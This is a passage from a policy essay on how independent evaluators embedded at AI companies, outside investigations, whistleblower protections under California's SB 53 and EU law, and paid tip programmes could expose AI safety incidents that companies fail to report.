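Raising the chance of discovery from 5% to 20% would require people who can see what a company chose not to report. Two AI companies gave such people access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

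OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These evaluators could audit unreported events as described earlier, but their current terms are poorly suited to it. A bank examiner has a legal right to see the bank's files, whereas an assessor at OpenAI would need the company's consent to examine closed incidents outside the agreed scope. A redaction could remove the name of the affected system, which an authority would need to warn its owner. A delay in publication could last longer than California's 15-day reporting deadline.

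When evaluators publish a case, the authority also gets only the same information as the public, at the same time. Lawmakers could let evaluators send disputed cases directly to the authority, with the same confidentiality as an ordinary incident report, and let the authority decide whether the company should have filed. They could also guarantee evaluators' access by law, because an evaluator that embarrasses a company now has to worry that it won't be invited back.

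An outside investigation may still be necessary after a company reports an incident. GovAI notes that the investigations of the summer's incidents were voluntary and limited, and left important questions unanswered. The EU's rules do not require an independent investigation, even of a serious incident. GovAI recommends requiring one for the most serious incidents and near misses. Such an investigation would also show whether the company's report was accurate.

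Whistleblowers can reveal what an audit sample may miss, such as a meeting at which managers decided not to tell anyone about an incident. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who saw the logs would have to rely on other laws.

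The narrow reporting trigger weakens the protection further. California officials decided that the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported, so an employee who revealed a similar breach could not argue that the company had broken its duty to report, and would instead have to show a catastrophic danger. A decision not to tell the police about a violent user would usually fall outside the act.

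EU law is broader in this respect. Since August 2026, its whistleblower rules have protected people, including contractors, who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office also runs an anonymous channel for tips. A contractor would still need reasonable grounds to believe the company had broken the law, which is hard to judge when lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers internal tests.

Lawmakers could also pay for information. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN evaluated 198 new tips and referrals about Bank Secrecy Act violations under its whistleblower programme, which offers rewards and protection. FinCEN will not invite applications for rewards until it completes the necessary rule, so the number of tips may rise. Some tips will be wrong, since an employee may see an alarming log but not the innocent explanation for it. But even a mistaken tip gives auditors a specific file to open, which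 is quicker than searching thousands of harmless cases for a missed one.
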